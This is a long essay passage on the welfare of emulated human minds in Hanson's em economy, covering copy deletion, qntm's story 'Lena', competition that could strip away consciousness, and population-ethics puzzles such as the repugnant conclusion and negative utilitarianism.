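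Another of his examples resembles Hanson's plumber, except that the original em spends every day on holiday. Each morning her employer makes a thousand copies of her, has them work for 24 hours and then deletes them. They start work in good spirits because they remember a life of constant holidays.

Hanson told io9 that an em who works for eight hours and then ends costs a third as much per working hour as one who also rests for sixteen, so he expects most workers to be short-lived copies. An employer could instead retire copies to a slow virtual life, but eight hours of retirement would double the cost of an eight-hour shift, unless the retired copy ran so slowly that interest on savings helped to pay for the retirement.

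Hanson compares the end of such a copy to being too drunk at a party to remember it later. The copy loses only what has happened since she split off, and someone else still has everything from before. Ems who see deletion this way can accept profitable jobs that others refuse, so he expects their attitude to spread. Alexander asks whether deleting them would be murder, but adds that the answer hardly affects the forecast, because ems who object will not get the work. Since the work goes to ems who accept deletion, their calm about it is poor evidence that it is harmless.

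The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He had taken sleeping pills that left him awake for a while but erased his memory of the end of the evening. He thought that someone about to die while a replica lived on was in much the same position, and that dying this way was about as good as ordinary survival. On his view, the company with the holidaying original would be causing a great deal of memory loss. On the opposing view, each copy is a separate person from the moment she wakes, and a similar person elsewhere does not make up for her death, so the company would be killing 365,000 people a year.

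The comparison with forgetting fits the surgeon better than the holidaymaker. Only one surgeon is awake at a time, and each starts from the same point as the last. The holidaymaker and her copies are awake at the same time, so it is harder to describe the end of one as a lapse in another's memory. The comparison also weakens the longer a copy runs. A copy who has worked for five years may have friends and skills that nobody else remembers acquiring, and few people would treat the loss of five years as lightly as the loss of an evening.

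Whichever view of deletion is right, dreading it is a separate harm. If an employer deleted a contented copy without warning, she would lose whatever future she might have had, but she would not suffer. If he falsely told her that she was about to be deleted, she might spend the last hour of her workday in terror, even though she would survive. Someone concerned only with suffering would object to the lie but not, for the copy's sake, to the deletion.

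If every copy of the holidaymaker spent her final hour in dread, the company would cause 1,000 hours of dread a day. The original would remember none of it, and each morning she would agree to another thousand copies knowing only how relaxed she feels about deletion when it will happen to someone else. An employer who wanted her informed consent could save one copy at the end of the day and let the original talk to that copy.

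### "Lena"

The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about the first working scan of a human brain. Miguel Acevedo, a young neurologist, has the scan made in 2031 and survives it. He later tries to stop others from using it without his permission, but American courts rule that he has no right to control it. By the time of the article, copies of him have together lived more than 150 billion years of experience, much of it at work.

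Users like the scan because it wakes up cheerful and cooperative. Acevedo was scanned before anyone knew what would happen to uploads, whereas most people scanned later wake in terror and need harsh treatment before they will work. His good mood is genuine, but it rests on a false belief about the future.

This is a problem for Hanson's point about the first volunteers. They might well receive good treatment from the people who scanned them, but a saved copy can outlast the company, laws and promises that made scanning seem safe. Later owners would not need new volunteers as long as the old ones remained useful.

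The story shows how these things could fit together, but it isn't evidence of how likely they are. Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, notes that the story's author, qntm, aimed to explore dehumanization and automation. A 2022 follow-up by qntm is titled "'Lena' Isn't About Uploading".

### How small a minority could dominate

Even if most ems lived well, a badly treated minority could account for most of the suffering. Suppose the victims suffer *k* times as much per hour of experience as ordinary ems do on average. The victims account for more than half of all suffering once their share of all the hours lived exceeds

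1/(1 + *k*)

The table applies this to a trillion ems running at equal speeds.

| Victims' suffering compared with an ordinary em's | Share needed for half of all suffering | Number of victims |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | 91 billion |
| 100 times | 0.99% | 9.9 billion |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1 billion |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% | 1 million |

Nobody knows how to measure *k*, and some philosophers doubt that torture and mild boredom belong on the same scale. *The Future of Slavery* estimates that about 0.3% of people are now in slavery, mostly in debt bondage. If the same share of ems were victims, their suffering would have to be more than about 330 times as intense as everyone else's to make up most of the total.

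The threshold also falls as life improves for the majority. If ordinary ems hardly suffered, *k* would be enormous, and a handful of victims would account for most of the suffering. A minority can therefore dominate the suffering in a very good world as well as in a terrible one. Whether the contentment of the rest could outweigh that suffering is a separate moral question.

In an online discussion of this danger, Hanson distinguished the amount of torture from its share of all experience. He said that anyone troubled by the amount should be troubled by any growing civilization. He expects the share to stay small because torture is not usually profitable and even rich sadists could afford only a small fraction of the world's computing. He may well be right about the share. But if victims suffered a thousand times as much as other ems, and inspectors kept 99.9% of em hardware free of abuse,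 half of all the suffering would still occur on the remaining 0.1%.

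## Economies whose workers feel nothing

A thief or sadist could not hurt a worker who was unable to feel. Competition might produce such workers without anyone intending it, if feeling used time or hardware and workers without it were therefore cheaper to run.

Workers could lose feeling to different degrees, and people who discuss the subject often confuse these possibilities. Suppose competition keeps reshaping Ruth, the emulated accountant. She might lose consciousness, so that her program balanced the accounts without anyone experiencing the work. She might still see the figures and notice errors, but find nothing pleasant or unpleasant. Or she might still be able to enjoy things, but have nothing in her life except accounts. Bostrom describes all three, some in his 2004 paper on human evolution and others in *Superintelligence*.

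| What happens to Ruth | Where Bostrom describes it |
|---|---|
| She is no longer conscious | "The Mindless Outsourcers" (2004) and "Unconscious outsourcers?" (2014) |
| She is conscious but feels neither pleasure nor pain | A passage on motivation in *Superintelligence* (2014) |
| She can feel both, but her life is all drudgery | "All-Work-And-No-Fun" (2004) |

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that pleasure and pain might vanish because they are a legacy of animal brains. A designer could instead give an artificial agent an explicit utility function, which scores possible outcomes, and have the agent pick the action with the highest expected score. Bostrom calls the loss of consciousness a slightly more radical possibility. He thinks it is most likely with AI, whose structure may be very unlike a brain's, but that an em economy could also end up without consciousness if engineers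 kept modifying ems or built AI to replace them.

In the 2004 paper, Bostrom imagines a different kind of drudgery, in which conscious workers work without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic statistic. They might not be in pain, but their world would have lost humour, love, games, art and friendship.

### Outsourcing a mind piece by piece

The 2004 paper also describes how an economy of conscious ems could turn into one without consciousness. In this scenario, neuroscience advances until engineers can isolate modules, the parts of an emulated brain that do particular jobs such as arithmetic or language, and connect them to modules from other brains. The modules may need training before they can exchange information. Those that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which spreads the standard. Where several standards survive, some modules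 specialize in translating between them.

An em can now stop doing her own sums and buy time from a company Bostrom calls Arithmetic-Modules Inc. Later she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and then an executive module that reads her goals and manages her life to meet them. Every purchase saves her money. Bostrom compares ems who keep their abilities to people who knit their own cardigans. In the earlier example, an emulated lawyer earned 10.5 and cost 10 to run. If renting a shared language module cut that cost to 9, a lawyer who rented one could work for 9.5, and at that wage a lawyer who used her own could no longer pay for her hardware.

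Once an em has outsourced her arithmetic, her language and her decisions, it becomes hard to say who is left. Few people think a surgeon harms anyone by removing a faulty piece of brain if the rest works better afterward. Most people also assume that a corporation or a state has no consciousness beyond that of its members. An economy could consist entirely of modules too simple, and organizations too loosely connected, to feel anything, with nothing resembling a person in between.

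This scenario requires that minds can be split efficiently into separate modules, and Bostrom accepts that they might not be. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module fitted to it, and both might need a matching executive module. The most productive unit could then be about as complex as a human mind. But Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect that outcome. Human minds evolved in brains that cannot copy their parts or send large amounts of data to one another, and without those limits the best design could be quite different.

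Also, outsourcing would end experience only if the modules felt nothing. A module taken from a human brain might keep some feeling of its own, in which case the economy would still have inhabitants who feel, though they would be fragments of the original minds.

### Whether play could survive as a signal

Play and art might survive if they helped ems impress each other. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a signal that is hard to fake, since only a healthy bird can carry one. Jokes, dancing and generous parties may give similar evidence of intelligence, fitness or wealth. Consciousness might also survive if it made such displays possible.

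Bostrom doubts that this would save much. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which ems would not need because they reproduce by copying. Ems could also prove their qualities using fewer resources. Banks already judge loan applicants by their account statements rather than their watches, and in future an auditing firm might inspect a mind directly and certify what it found. Early engineers might not understand brains well enough for that, but an employer could give a copy of the applicant a week's trial.

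Any displays that survived might be worthless. At potlatch ceremonies, rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed large amounts of their own property to gain prestige. Gang violence can also be a display of toughness. Bostrom asks whether the signals of future minds would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak.

### Alexander's Ascended Economy

Alexander is more confident than Bostrom that competition would remove what humans value. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), he argues that ems who could edit themselves and each other would have to give up whatever did not maximize output, including love, family, art and hobbies. The title comes from Bostrom, who described an economy full of technical marvels but empty of conscious beings as "a Disneyland with no children". Alexander's one faint hope, in a passage he labels "total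 crackpottery", is that patterns in the economy's activity might start to copy themselves, evolve and eventually become minds that experience the economy much as humans experience physics.

His review of *The Age of Em* places Hanson's world on a spectrum between today's economy and an "Ascended Economy". He takes this idea from the philosopher Nick Land, though he is unsure he has read Land correctly. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers want to feed their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football. The company then replaces each of these people with software or robots because that is more profitable. Eventually it makes batteries for lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies, in an economy that keeps growing but benefits nobody.

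Ems fall somewhere between humans and machines, and those without free time are closer to machines. Ems whose employers have edited them are closer still. Hanson expects that many ems might suppress their sexual desire to save time. Alexander also imagines a stimulant that acts only on chosen parts of the brain, so that thoughts never drift from the task, and a switch that lets a manager control an employee's reward centre. He writes on Slate Star Codex that he sees almost no interesting difference between such ems and machines, and is unsure what it would mean for them to be conscious.

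But an em with a stimulated reward centre might feel wonderful. Alexander admits that if employers stimulated it generously, they would create a milder version of a universe converted to hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He objects mainly to the narrowness of these lives, and that objection would stand even if they were full of pleasure.

Readers also questioned how an economy could have no human customers. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* gives the example of one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade and expand forever without selling anything to a person. Alexander concedes that such a loop would probably have to form by accident. The first companies sell to humans, the next ones sell to those companies, and nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that benefits no one. Human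 shareholders would also ultimately own every company. He does not expect this future, because he thinks superintelligent AI would transform the world first.

### Hanson's defence of the distracted worker

Hanson answered the review in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias. He thinks Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and motivation does not seem to be the main reason. Letting their minds wander helps people notice problems and opportunities they would miss while focused on the current task. People who focus only on their immediate work often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and play office politics, and love and sex can help hold relationships together. All these traits helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expects employers to adapt them instead of starting from scratch.

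Hanson's example is Alexander, who worked full time as a psychiatrist and still wrote long essays in his spare time. Hanson doubts that Alexander would be much more productive on drugs that suppressed his sexual desire and stray thoughts. He thinks many copies of Alexander, more or less as he is, would be in demand in an em economy. He adds that most of the people we admire are workaholics, so we should be able to see value in ems who resemble them.

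The claim about usefulness is stronger than the one about admiration. People may admire a driven scientist partly because she cares about the problem and could have chosen an easier life. An em whose employer had removed every other interest would not have had that choice. But breaks may also be less useful for ems than for humans, since an employer could replace a tired worker with a rested copy.

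Hanson limits his defence to the early em era. A commenter on his post explained why that era might be short. Suppose researchers produce a version of an em that does the same work with 10% less computing. Its copies could take over an entire industry, and a licence fee of 5% of their wages would give the researchers that share of the industry's wages until someone improved on their version. With such large rewards, many teams would look for parts of the mind to remove.

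### Losing what matters in one step or in millions

Peter McCluskey analyses the danger that ems will lose whatever is worth protecting in "Ems Evolve", a post on his blog Bayesian Investor. He calls this thing X, because people disagree about whether it is consciousness, fun or something else. He considers two extremes, in which ems lose X in a single step or in millions of tiny ones.

In the single-step case, everyone can agree on what X is and which ems have it, but ems without X copy themselves more cheaply. McCluskey asks why anyone would make such copies. If nobody can observe X, nobody will know that it has gone. If people care about X only in the abstract, they may stop caring once it becomes inconvenient, as people who feared that cameras would steal their souls tended to do once cameras became useful. He takes this as evidence that X did not matter much to them. The comparison doesn't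 quite fit if X is consciousness, because people who stopped worrying about their souls remained conscious.

He worries more about an X that is real but hard to measure, such as happiness. Farming or the industrial revolution may have made people less happy for a very long time, and stopping either would have taken unusual global cooperation.

The gradual case resembles Bostrom's outsourcers. Suppose an em can give up one millionth of the features she cares about and double her amount of all the others. This looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next one. If the values of the features add up, she should keep accepting until she has two left. Giving up one of those would double the other and leave her as well off as before, while giving up the last would leave her with nothing. She could end up with an astronomical amount of a single feature, perhaps curiosity without humour, friendship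 or pleasure. If the features are valuable only in combination, the trades would have made her far worse off long before that.

McCluskey takes a little comfort from the final step, where an em would have no selfish reason to continue. But he expects the incentives to be bad until then, so ems would have to agree on limits. The international ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, shows that global agreements can work when countries agree on the goal and can detect cheating easily. Efforts to limit carbon emissions and nuclear weapons have had less conclusive results. Inspectors enforcing a ban on emptied minds would need access to almost any software, and would have to understand it well enough that its owner could not mislead them.

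Enforcement might not need to be perfect. McCluskey suggests that authorities could wait to act until violators made up about 1% of the population, much as police keep crime at a tolerable level. Whether this works depends on how quickly the violators multiply. If scanning destroyed consciousness, unconscious ems would be competing with biological humans, whose numbers hardly change from month to month. An em population that doubled every month would grow from 1% of the total to half in under seven months.

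If someone instead edited consciousness out of an existing em, the savings would probably be small. Suppose ordinary ems double every 33 days and edited ones every 30. The edited ems would take about six years to grow from 1% to half of all ems. Ordinary ems running a thousand times faster than humans would experience that as 6,000 years, which would give them plenty of time to react.

McCluskey worries less about a future of all work and no fun, because he thinks engineers could design minds to enjoy work without losing much that he values. He still worries about the storage needed for the instructions that make a mind value fun. They would take up only a tiny part of the mind, but even that can matter over enough rounds of copying. He is fairly optimistic that ems would keep an agreement to preserve these instructions, because they would take up so little space.

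### Whether ems would be conscious in the first place

Bostrom's outsourcers lose consciousness over time, whereas Caplan doubts that ems would ever have it. In an assessment of *The Age of Em* on Econlib, he predicts that if ems are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish", but he asks why anyone would expect mere simulations to be conscious. He also complains that Hanson assumes throughout that ems are as human as anyone else. He says a truly agnostic author would have spent about half the book on biological humans, while Hanson spends about 2% of it on them.

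Caplan gives no argument there for his doubt. A reader asked whether he was following the philosopher John Searle, who denied that running a program could be enough to produce a mind. Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. The philosopher David Chalmers argues for the opposite conclusion by imagining that a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that do the same job. Her behaviour would not change, so if her experience faded, she would still sincerely describe vivid colours and sharp pains that she hardly experienced. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about her own mind, and concludes that the chips would preserve her experience.

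Asking the ems would not settle whether they are conscious. A faithful emulation of Ruth would insist that it was conscious even if it wasn't, because Ruth would insist that she was. Wages would not settle the question either, since employers would pay for an em's work whether or not it felt anything.

If Caplan is right, Hanson's economy could still be good for the biological humans who owned it, while machines that felt nothing did the work. The economy would have no conscious inhabitants only if the humans died out, or if they all uploaded themselves in the mistaken belief that they would survive.

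### Pure replicators

An agent that does not care about feelings may still have them. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, makes this distinction with the term "pure replicator". Qualia Computing's *Wireheading Done Right* (2016) defines one as an intelligence that is indifferent to how its own or others' experiences feel and puts all its resources into surviving and reproducing. It has an advantage over kinder rivals because it puts no resources into improving the world.

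The essay applies the idea to Hanson's scenario. Most ems' work is nearly always boring, and they feel close to neutral or slightly bad while doing it. If smiling uses energy and attention without raising output, it disappears. Their employers may be no happier, because they also have to cut costs.

Gómez-Emilsson (2017), in *The Universal Plot*, gives a formal version. An intelligence has to choose a system, such as a mind, to do some task. It picks the one with the highest value of

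∑ *P*(*i*) × *U*(*e*, *v*)

where *P*(*i*) is the probability that the system will face situation *i*, *e* is how efficiently the system handles that situation, *v* is how good or bad it feels while doing so, and *U* is the value the intelligence places on the combination. An altruistic intelligence counts both *e* and *v*. A pure replicator counts only *e*.

Suppose one version of Ruth does 100 units of work a day and feels +5, while another does 101 units and feels −50. An employer who values each point of feeling at a tenth of a unit of work scores them at 100.5 and 96 and runs the happy one. A pure replicator, which counts only output, scores them at 100 and 101 and runs the miserable one. If an unconscious version could do 102 units, the pure replicator would switch to that, so it would use suffering workers only while they were the most productive.

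The outcome therefore depends on which kinds of mind compute most efficiently. Gómez-Emilsson considers a lucky universe in which only pleasant states have an advantage, so even the most ruthless replicators would fill it with bliss. He compares the opposite case, in which only unpleasant states have an advantage, to hell. He thinks it more likely that each kind of state would be useful for some tasks. A fully optimized brain might also need no consciousness at all.

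His approach assumes that every experience has a definite, measurable degree of pleasantness, which many philosophers deny. He also thinks consciousness may do computing that is hard to do any other way, and he discusses Pearce's idea that the brain exploits quantum effects, though he admits the brain seems too hot for this. If consciousness gives no such advantage, pure replicators would have less reason to keep it, and their economy would be more likely to end up with no experience at all than with great suffering.

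### How bad an empty economy would be

Bostrom regards an economy without conscious beings as a catastrophe because its wealth would benefit nobody. He does not object to minds made of silicon, or to unconscious machines that make conscious people richer. But he would consider it a disaster if unconscious competitors took over nearly everything else, even if the number of conscious people did not fall. He compares these competitors to a fire because they would consume resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

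Under strong negative utilitarianism, only reducing suffering matters, so those missing lives are no loss. An economy in which nobody feels anything is as good as one in which everyone is blissful, and better than a happy economy with a single tormented em. Even a well-run em world would probably contain some victims of theft or cruelty, so an economy whose workers feel nothing could be among the best outcomes a strict suffering reducer could realistically hope for, unless simulations or subprocesses inside it suffered. Someone with a weaker suffering-focused view would regret the missing happiness but might still accept its loss to avoid the suffering.

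Bostrom might agree with suffering reducers about the worst cases, since an economy whose workers feel nothing would presumably be better than one full of workers like the one on his treadmill. They would disagree about economies where most ems are content. Bostrom would have reason to protect those ems, while a strict suffering reducer might be willing to see them replaced by unfeeling machines.

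The two approaches could also rank Ruth's possible fates differently. If she stayed conscious but her life was all drudgery, someone who valued consciousness might think that better than her disappearance, since she could still understand things and take some pride in her work. Someone who cared only about reducing suffering would count her boredom and strain, and would prefer her to feel nothing. It would make no difference to them whether she was unconscious or conscious without pleasure or pain.

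How an economy lost its conscious workers would also matter. Bostrom's outsourcers start as conscious ems, and trillions of them might live under intense competition before the last one lost consciousness. Someone who cared only about reducing suffering would have to weigh any suffering during that transition against the suffering prevented afterward.

People could also be wrong about whether ems were conscious. If they treated unconscious ems as conscious, they might give the world's resources to machines that could not benefit from them, which is the loss Bostrom fears. If they made the opposite mistake, they would see no reason to inspect conscious ems' working conditions or to stop anyone from torturing them.

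## How moral views differ over the same em world

People could agree on every fact about an em economy and still disagree about whether it was good. Suppose a trillion ems exist. Life is mildly good for 90% of them (+1 each), neutral for 9% (0 each), and torment for 1% (−50 each). The numbers are invented, and using them assumes that someone could measure and compare how well each life goes.

Classical utilitarians add up all welfare and let one unit of happiness cancel one unit of suffering. Averaged over all ems, the good lives add 0.9 and the tormented ones subtract 0.5, so this world scores +0.4 per em, or 400 billion in total. Someone who thinks suffering matters three times as much as happiness would subtract 1.5 and get −0.6. The score turns negative once suffering counts more than 1.8 times as much as happiness.

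A classical utilitarian who put torment at −150 instead of −50 would also get −0.6. Two people who reject this economy may therefore disagree about ethics, or only about how bad torment is. Readers can find their own exchange rate by imagining that the ems are copies that last a day, and that they must live through a thousand of those days in a row, of which 900 are mildly pleasant, 90 are neutral and ten are torment. Anyone who would rather experience nothing is either using a rate above 1.8 or thinks that no number of pleasant days could make up for the torment.

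### Three worlds compared

The table compares the em world with an empty one, which scores 0, and with a world of ten billion people whose lives are all at +10.

| Moral view | A trillion ems | Ten billion people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical total utilitarianism | +400 billion | +100 billion | Ems, ten billion, empty |
| Total view, suffering counts three times | −600 billion | +100 billion | Ten billion, empty, ems |
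| Total view, critical level of 0.5 | −100 billion | +95 billion | Ten billion, empty, ems |
| Average utilitarianism | +0.4 | +10 | Ten billion, ems |
| Negative utilitarianism | −500 billion | 0 or less | Empty, ten billion, ems |

On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that it exceeds some level above neutral, here 0.5. Average utilitarians cannot rank the empty world, because it has no lives to average. A negative utilitarian gives the ten billion people a score of 0 only if none of them ever suffers.

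The table scores each life as a whole, so it makes the em world look better than it would to a negative utilitarian. An em at +1 might have had 100 units of happiness and 99 of suffering. A classical utilitarian would consider her mildly fortunate, but a negative utilitarian would count only the 99 units of suffering.

### The repugnant conclusion

A trillion ems at only +0.11 each would total 110 billion, more than the 100 billion total for the ten billion people at +10. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit pointed out that for any ten billion people with excellent lives, total utilitarians must prefer some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. He called this the repugnant conclusion.

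The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes how Parfit also reached this conclusion by small steps that many people accept. The first step starts with ten billion people at +10 and adds ten billion more at +3. This harms nobody, and the newcomers have worthwhile lives, so the larger world seems no worse. The second step moves to a world in which all twenty billion people are at +7. That world has a higher total, a higher average (7 rather than 6.5) and no inequality, so it seems better. Taking both steps seven times in all, with the numbers scaled down each time, leads to 1.28 trillion people at about +0.8.

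Anyone who prefers the original ten billion has to reject one of these steps. Average utilitarians reject the addition, because it lowers the average. But suppose ten billion humans at +10 are already alive when the first ems arrive. Adding a trillion contented ems at +1 would reduce the average to about 1.1, while adding a billion tormented ems at −50 would reduce it only to about 4.5. An average utilitarian would have to prefer adding the tormented ems. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. Critical-level views can also lead to it. With a critical level of 0.5, adding 127 ems at +0.1 would be worse than adding one at −50.

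In *The Repugnant Conclusion*, an overview of the debate, Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) argue that the problem arises for every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal. Economists are still looking for a way to avoid it, and *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) seeks one that keeps the standard axioms of population economics.

Other philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) argues that opposition to it rests on intuition alone, which several biases may distort. For instance, people are bad at imagining large numbers, so a trillion lives may feel much like a billion.

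Hanson seems to accept it too. The LessWrong post *Dulling the Bite of Mere Addition* describes him as famous for not finding such a crowded world repugnant. This fits with how he welcomes the trillions of lives that ems would add. If he is right that most ems would have lives worth living, a total utilitarian has a strong reason to welcome them, even if their lives are only slightly good.

The satirical dialogue *The Mere Cable Channel Addition Paradox* suggests a practical objection to Parfit's mere addition argument. A salesman tries to persuade a customer that buying more channels always makes her better off, but she notices that his larger packages come with extra money to pay for them. If she had that money, she would spend it on something else. The first step of Parfit's argument similarly adds people without taking anything from those already there. But in an em economy, the hardware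 that runs another worker could have given existing workers more free time, so adding her deprives them of that time.

How repugnant the conclusion seems also depends on what a life barely worth living is like. One reply to *Dulling the Bite of Mere Addition* mentions drab, short and "rollercoaster" lives, and lives of chronic irritation. An em economy could contain all of these. A copy that enjoys one day's work and then ends has a short life. Ruth, with her mornings of dread and contented evenings, has a life closer to the rollercoaster kind.

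The post argues that people find the crowded world repugnant partly because they assume its inhabitants must work to support themselves. If machines without feelings did the work, every added life could be entirely pleasant. But someone who wanted as many happy lives as possible would then choose the smallest minds that needed the fewest resources and still counted as people, and many people would find that repugnant in a different way.

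### The very repugnant conclusion

For a total utilitarian, enough mildly good lives can also make up for terrible ones. Given any population of very happy people, a total utilitarian must prefer some population that contains a great many terrible lives and a vast number of lives barely worth living. *The very repugnant conclusion* (Arrhenius, 2003) gives this stronger result its name.

A classical utilitarian ranks the invented em world above the happy world, even though the em world contains ten billion ems in torment, as many as the happy world's entire population. The tormented lives subtract 500 billion from the em world's total welfare, but it also has 900 billion ems at +1, and 600 billion of those would be enough to equal the happy world's total.

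The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that the mildly good lives could each include unbearable suffering, along with slightly more than enough bliss to make up for it. A classical utilitarian would assign a trillion ems living this way the same total welfare as a trillion living calm, mildly good lives.

The LessWrong post *The Very Repugnant Conclusion* notes that some people come to accept Parfit's conclusion but find the very repugnant one harder. However, Arrhenius proved that no way of ranking populations can avoid it while also meeting four other conditions that seem reasonable. One is that making everyone better off and adding people with good lives does not make a population worse. Another is that a population in which everyone is equally well off is better than one of the same size in which everyone is worse off.

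### Reasons to give suffering priority

Many arguments for suffering-focused ethics start from particular choices. One example, in an essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering, is whether to withhold anaesthetic from surgical patients to give equally intense pleasure to a larger group, a thousand Buddhist monks who are already perfectly serene. Most people would presumably give the patients the anaesthetic. A classical utilitarian can answer that nobody has felt a pleasure as intense as the pain of surgery without anaesthetic, so readers may be imagining something much weaker.

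Another argument is that happiness does not compensate for suffering when different people experience them. A person who endures a painful operation may enjoy good health afterward, but a tormented em gains nothing from the contentment of a trillion others. The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly objected to using one person for another's benefit. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, on the website Utilitarianism.net, replies that utilitarians know people are separate and deny only that this gives each person a veto over any policy that would leave her worse off in some way. The people who would benefit also have only one life each.

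Copying complicates this argument. Suppose Ruth's company runs 1,000 copies of her, and ten are in torment while the other 990 are content. The copies share her name and memories, and before the copying she might have accepted a 1% risk of torment, but the ten still do not feel the others' contentment.

Some philosophers doubt that pleasure could cancel pain even within one life. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, Clark Wolf (1997) thinks pleasure is good in itself but is not the opposite of suffering the way a credit is the opposite of a debt. On this view, the +0.4 is meaningless because it comes from subtracting suffering from pleasure, and the two do not share a scale.

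Ursula Le Guin's 1973 story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" describes a joyful city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in filth and misery. Some citizens leave when they find out, and many readers sympathize with them. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, doubts this sympathy shows that the child's suffering outweighs the city's happiness. Leaving does not help the child, and the citizens who leave may simply not want to take part in a wrong. Mogensen imagines a version in which the child lives far away and the city does not depend on her misery, but rescuing her would somehow destroy the city. In that version, Mogensen no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her there.

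The same distinction applies to ems. A company that frightened its accountants to raise their output would be using them as Omelas uses the child. A sadist who tortured a stolen copy would cause as much suffering, but nobody else's prosperity would depend on it.

### Suffering that no happiness could outweigh

Mogensen also sets out a formal argument that some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes the world worse, however many wonderful lives come with it. The name for this view is lexical threshold negative utilitarianism. Unlike strict negative utilitarianism, it leaves room for happiness to matter and to outweigh milder suffering. Mogensen does not endorse it, but derives it from two claims that many people find plausible:

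- For any number of good lives, some number of lives slightly worse than nothing would outweigh them.
- Some number of lives of constant agony, such as ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives slightly worse than nothing.

It follows that even one life of agony is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If it were no worse than a million of them, then two lives of agony would be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten quadrillion, which contradicts the claim about agony.

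Some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh the bliss of a trillion ems, and one life of agony is worse than all those slightly bad lives. One life of agony therefore outweighs the bliss as well, and the same reasoning works for any number of blissful ems.

The proof also assumes that any two populations are comparable, that rankings are consistent from one comparison to the next, and that people who are the same in both populations make no difference to the ranking. Mogensen finds comparability the easiest assumption to give up, but the others still imply that some number of lives of agony outweighs any amount of happiness. If that number is ten billion, the invented em economy has just enough lives of agony to outweigh all its happiness.

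A total utilitarian can avoid this problem by denying the claim about agony. Ten billion ems at −50 have a total of −500 billion, so more than 500 trillion lives at −0.001 would be worse. Philosophers call this the reverse repugnant conclusion, and many find it as hard to believe as Parfit's original repugnant conclusion.

Another escape is to say that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones could outweigh them. Lexical total utilitarianism does this by giving each life two scores, a main one for deep matters such as autonomy and meaning, and a minor one for small pleasures and discomforts. In the simplest version, the minor scores matter only when the main totals are equal.

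On this view, the value of the em world depends heavily on what the contented ems' lives are like. Suppose the tormented ems each have a main score of −1. If the others have only small pleasures, their main scores are 0 and the economy is worse than an empty world. But if more than ten billion ems have meaningful lives with a main score of +1, the economy is better than an empty world. Whether ems would take pride in difficult work, as Hanson claims, would then matter far more than how comfortable their virtual offices are.

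Thresholds also have problems. If only the very worst torture lies beyond the threshold, sparing one em a moment of it could justify inflicting slightly milder torture on billions of others. If the threshold is much lower, the view becomes nearly the same as strict negative utilitarianism. Even a tiny chance of one em suffering beyond the threshold might also seem to outweigh any certain benefit.

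Defenders can soften the jump at the threshold by suggesting that the happiness needed to make up for suffering rises faster and faster as the suffering becomes more intense, and grows without limit near the threshold. One torment might take a thousand happy lives to make up for, and a slightly worse one a billion. This does not settle where the threshold lies. In practice, someone who demands a trillion trillion happy lives for each tormented one differs little from someone who thinks no number is enough.

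### The objection from the empty world

The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is that it favours ending all life. Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* recounts that the philosopher Karl Popper recommended minimizing avoidable suffering as one of three principles for public policy, alongside tolerance and resistance to tyranny. In 1958, R. N. Smart turned the idea into a complete moral theory, named it "negative utilitarianism", and pointed out that its followers should support destroying the world, because even a violent destruction would cause less suffering than centuries of ordinary life.

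The Effective Altruism Forum post *Against Negative Utilitarianism* objects that a strict negative utilitarian would think it better to prevent one pinprick than to create any amount of happiness. The post adds that few people hold the strict version. It mainly criticizes threshold views, which it attributes to Tomasik and Knutsson among others.

But classical utilitarianism has similar implications. Replacing the ten billion happy people with the invented em economy would increase total welfare by 300 billion units. If killing them were the only way to free the necessary resources, classical utilitarianism implies that they should be killed, unless the side effects would reduce welfare by at least as much. Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, agrees that many famous counterexamples to negative utilitarianism have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism, and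 so give little reason to prefer the classical theory, but argues that some other counterexamples have no such counterpart.

Mogensen gives two replies that work better for threshold views than for the strict theory. The first is that the threshold might be so extreme that nobody will probably ever cross it, though this would be hard to maintain for an economy in which thieves could torture stolen copies. The second is that a ranking of outcomes does not by itself determine what anyone should do. Someone who thinks an empty world would be better could still believe that killing is wrong, or that humanity's survival matters for reasons unrelated to total welfare. Suffering-focused writers also cite their own moral uncertainty and the value of cooperating with people who disagree.

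Ord wrote that mainstream philosophers treat negative utilitarianism as a non-starter, and knew of none who had ever supported it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* answers that a view's popularity matters less than the arguments for it. Philosophers have since developed new versions. In *Exit duty generator*, Hayry bases a strict one on unmet needs instead of pain, and works out its implications for voluntary and involuntary extinction. On this version, if Ruth still needed rest or company and never got it, her life could count against the economy even if editing had removed her dread and she felt cheerful.

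### Hanson's ratings

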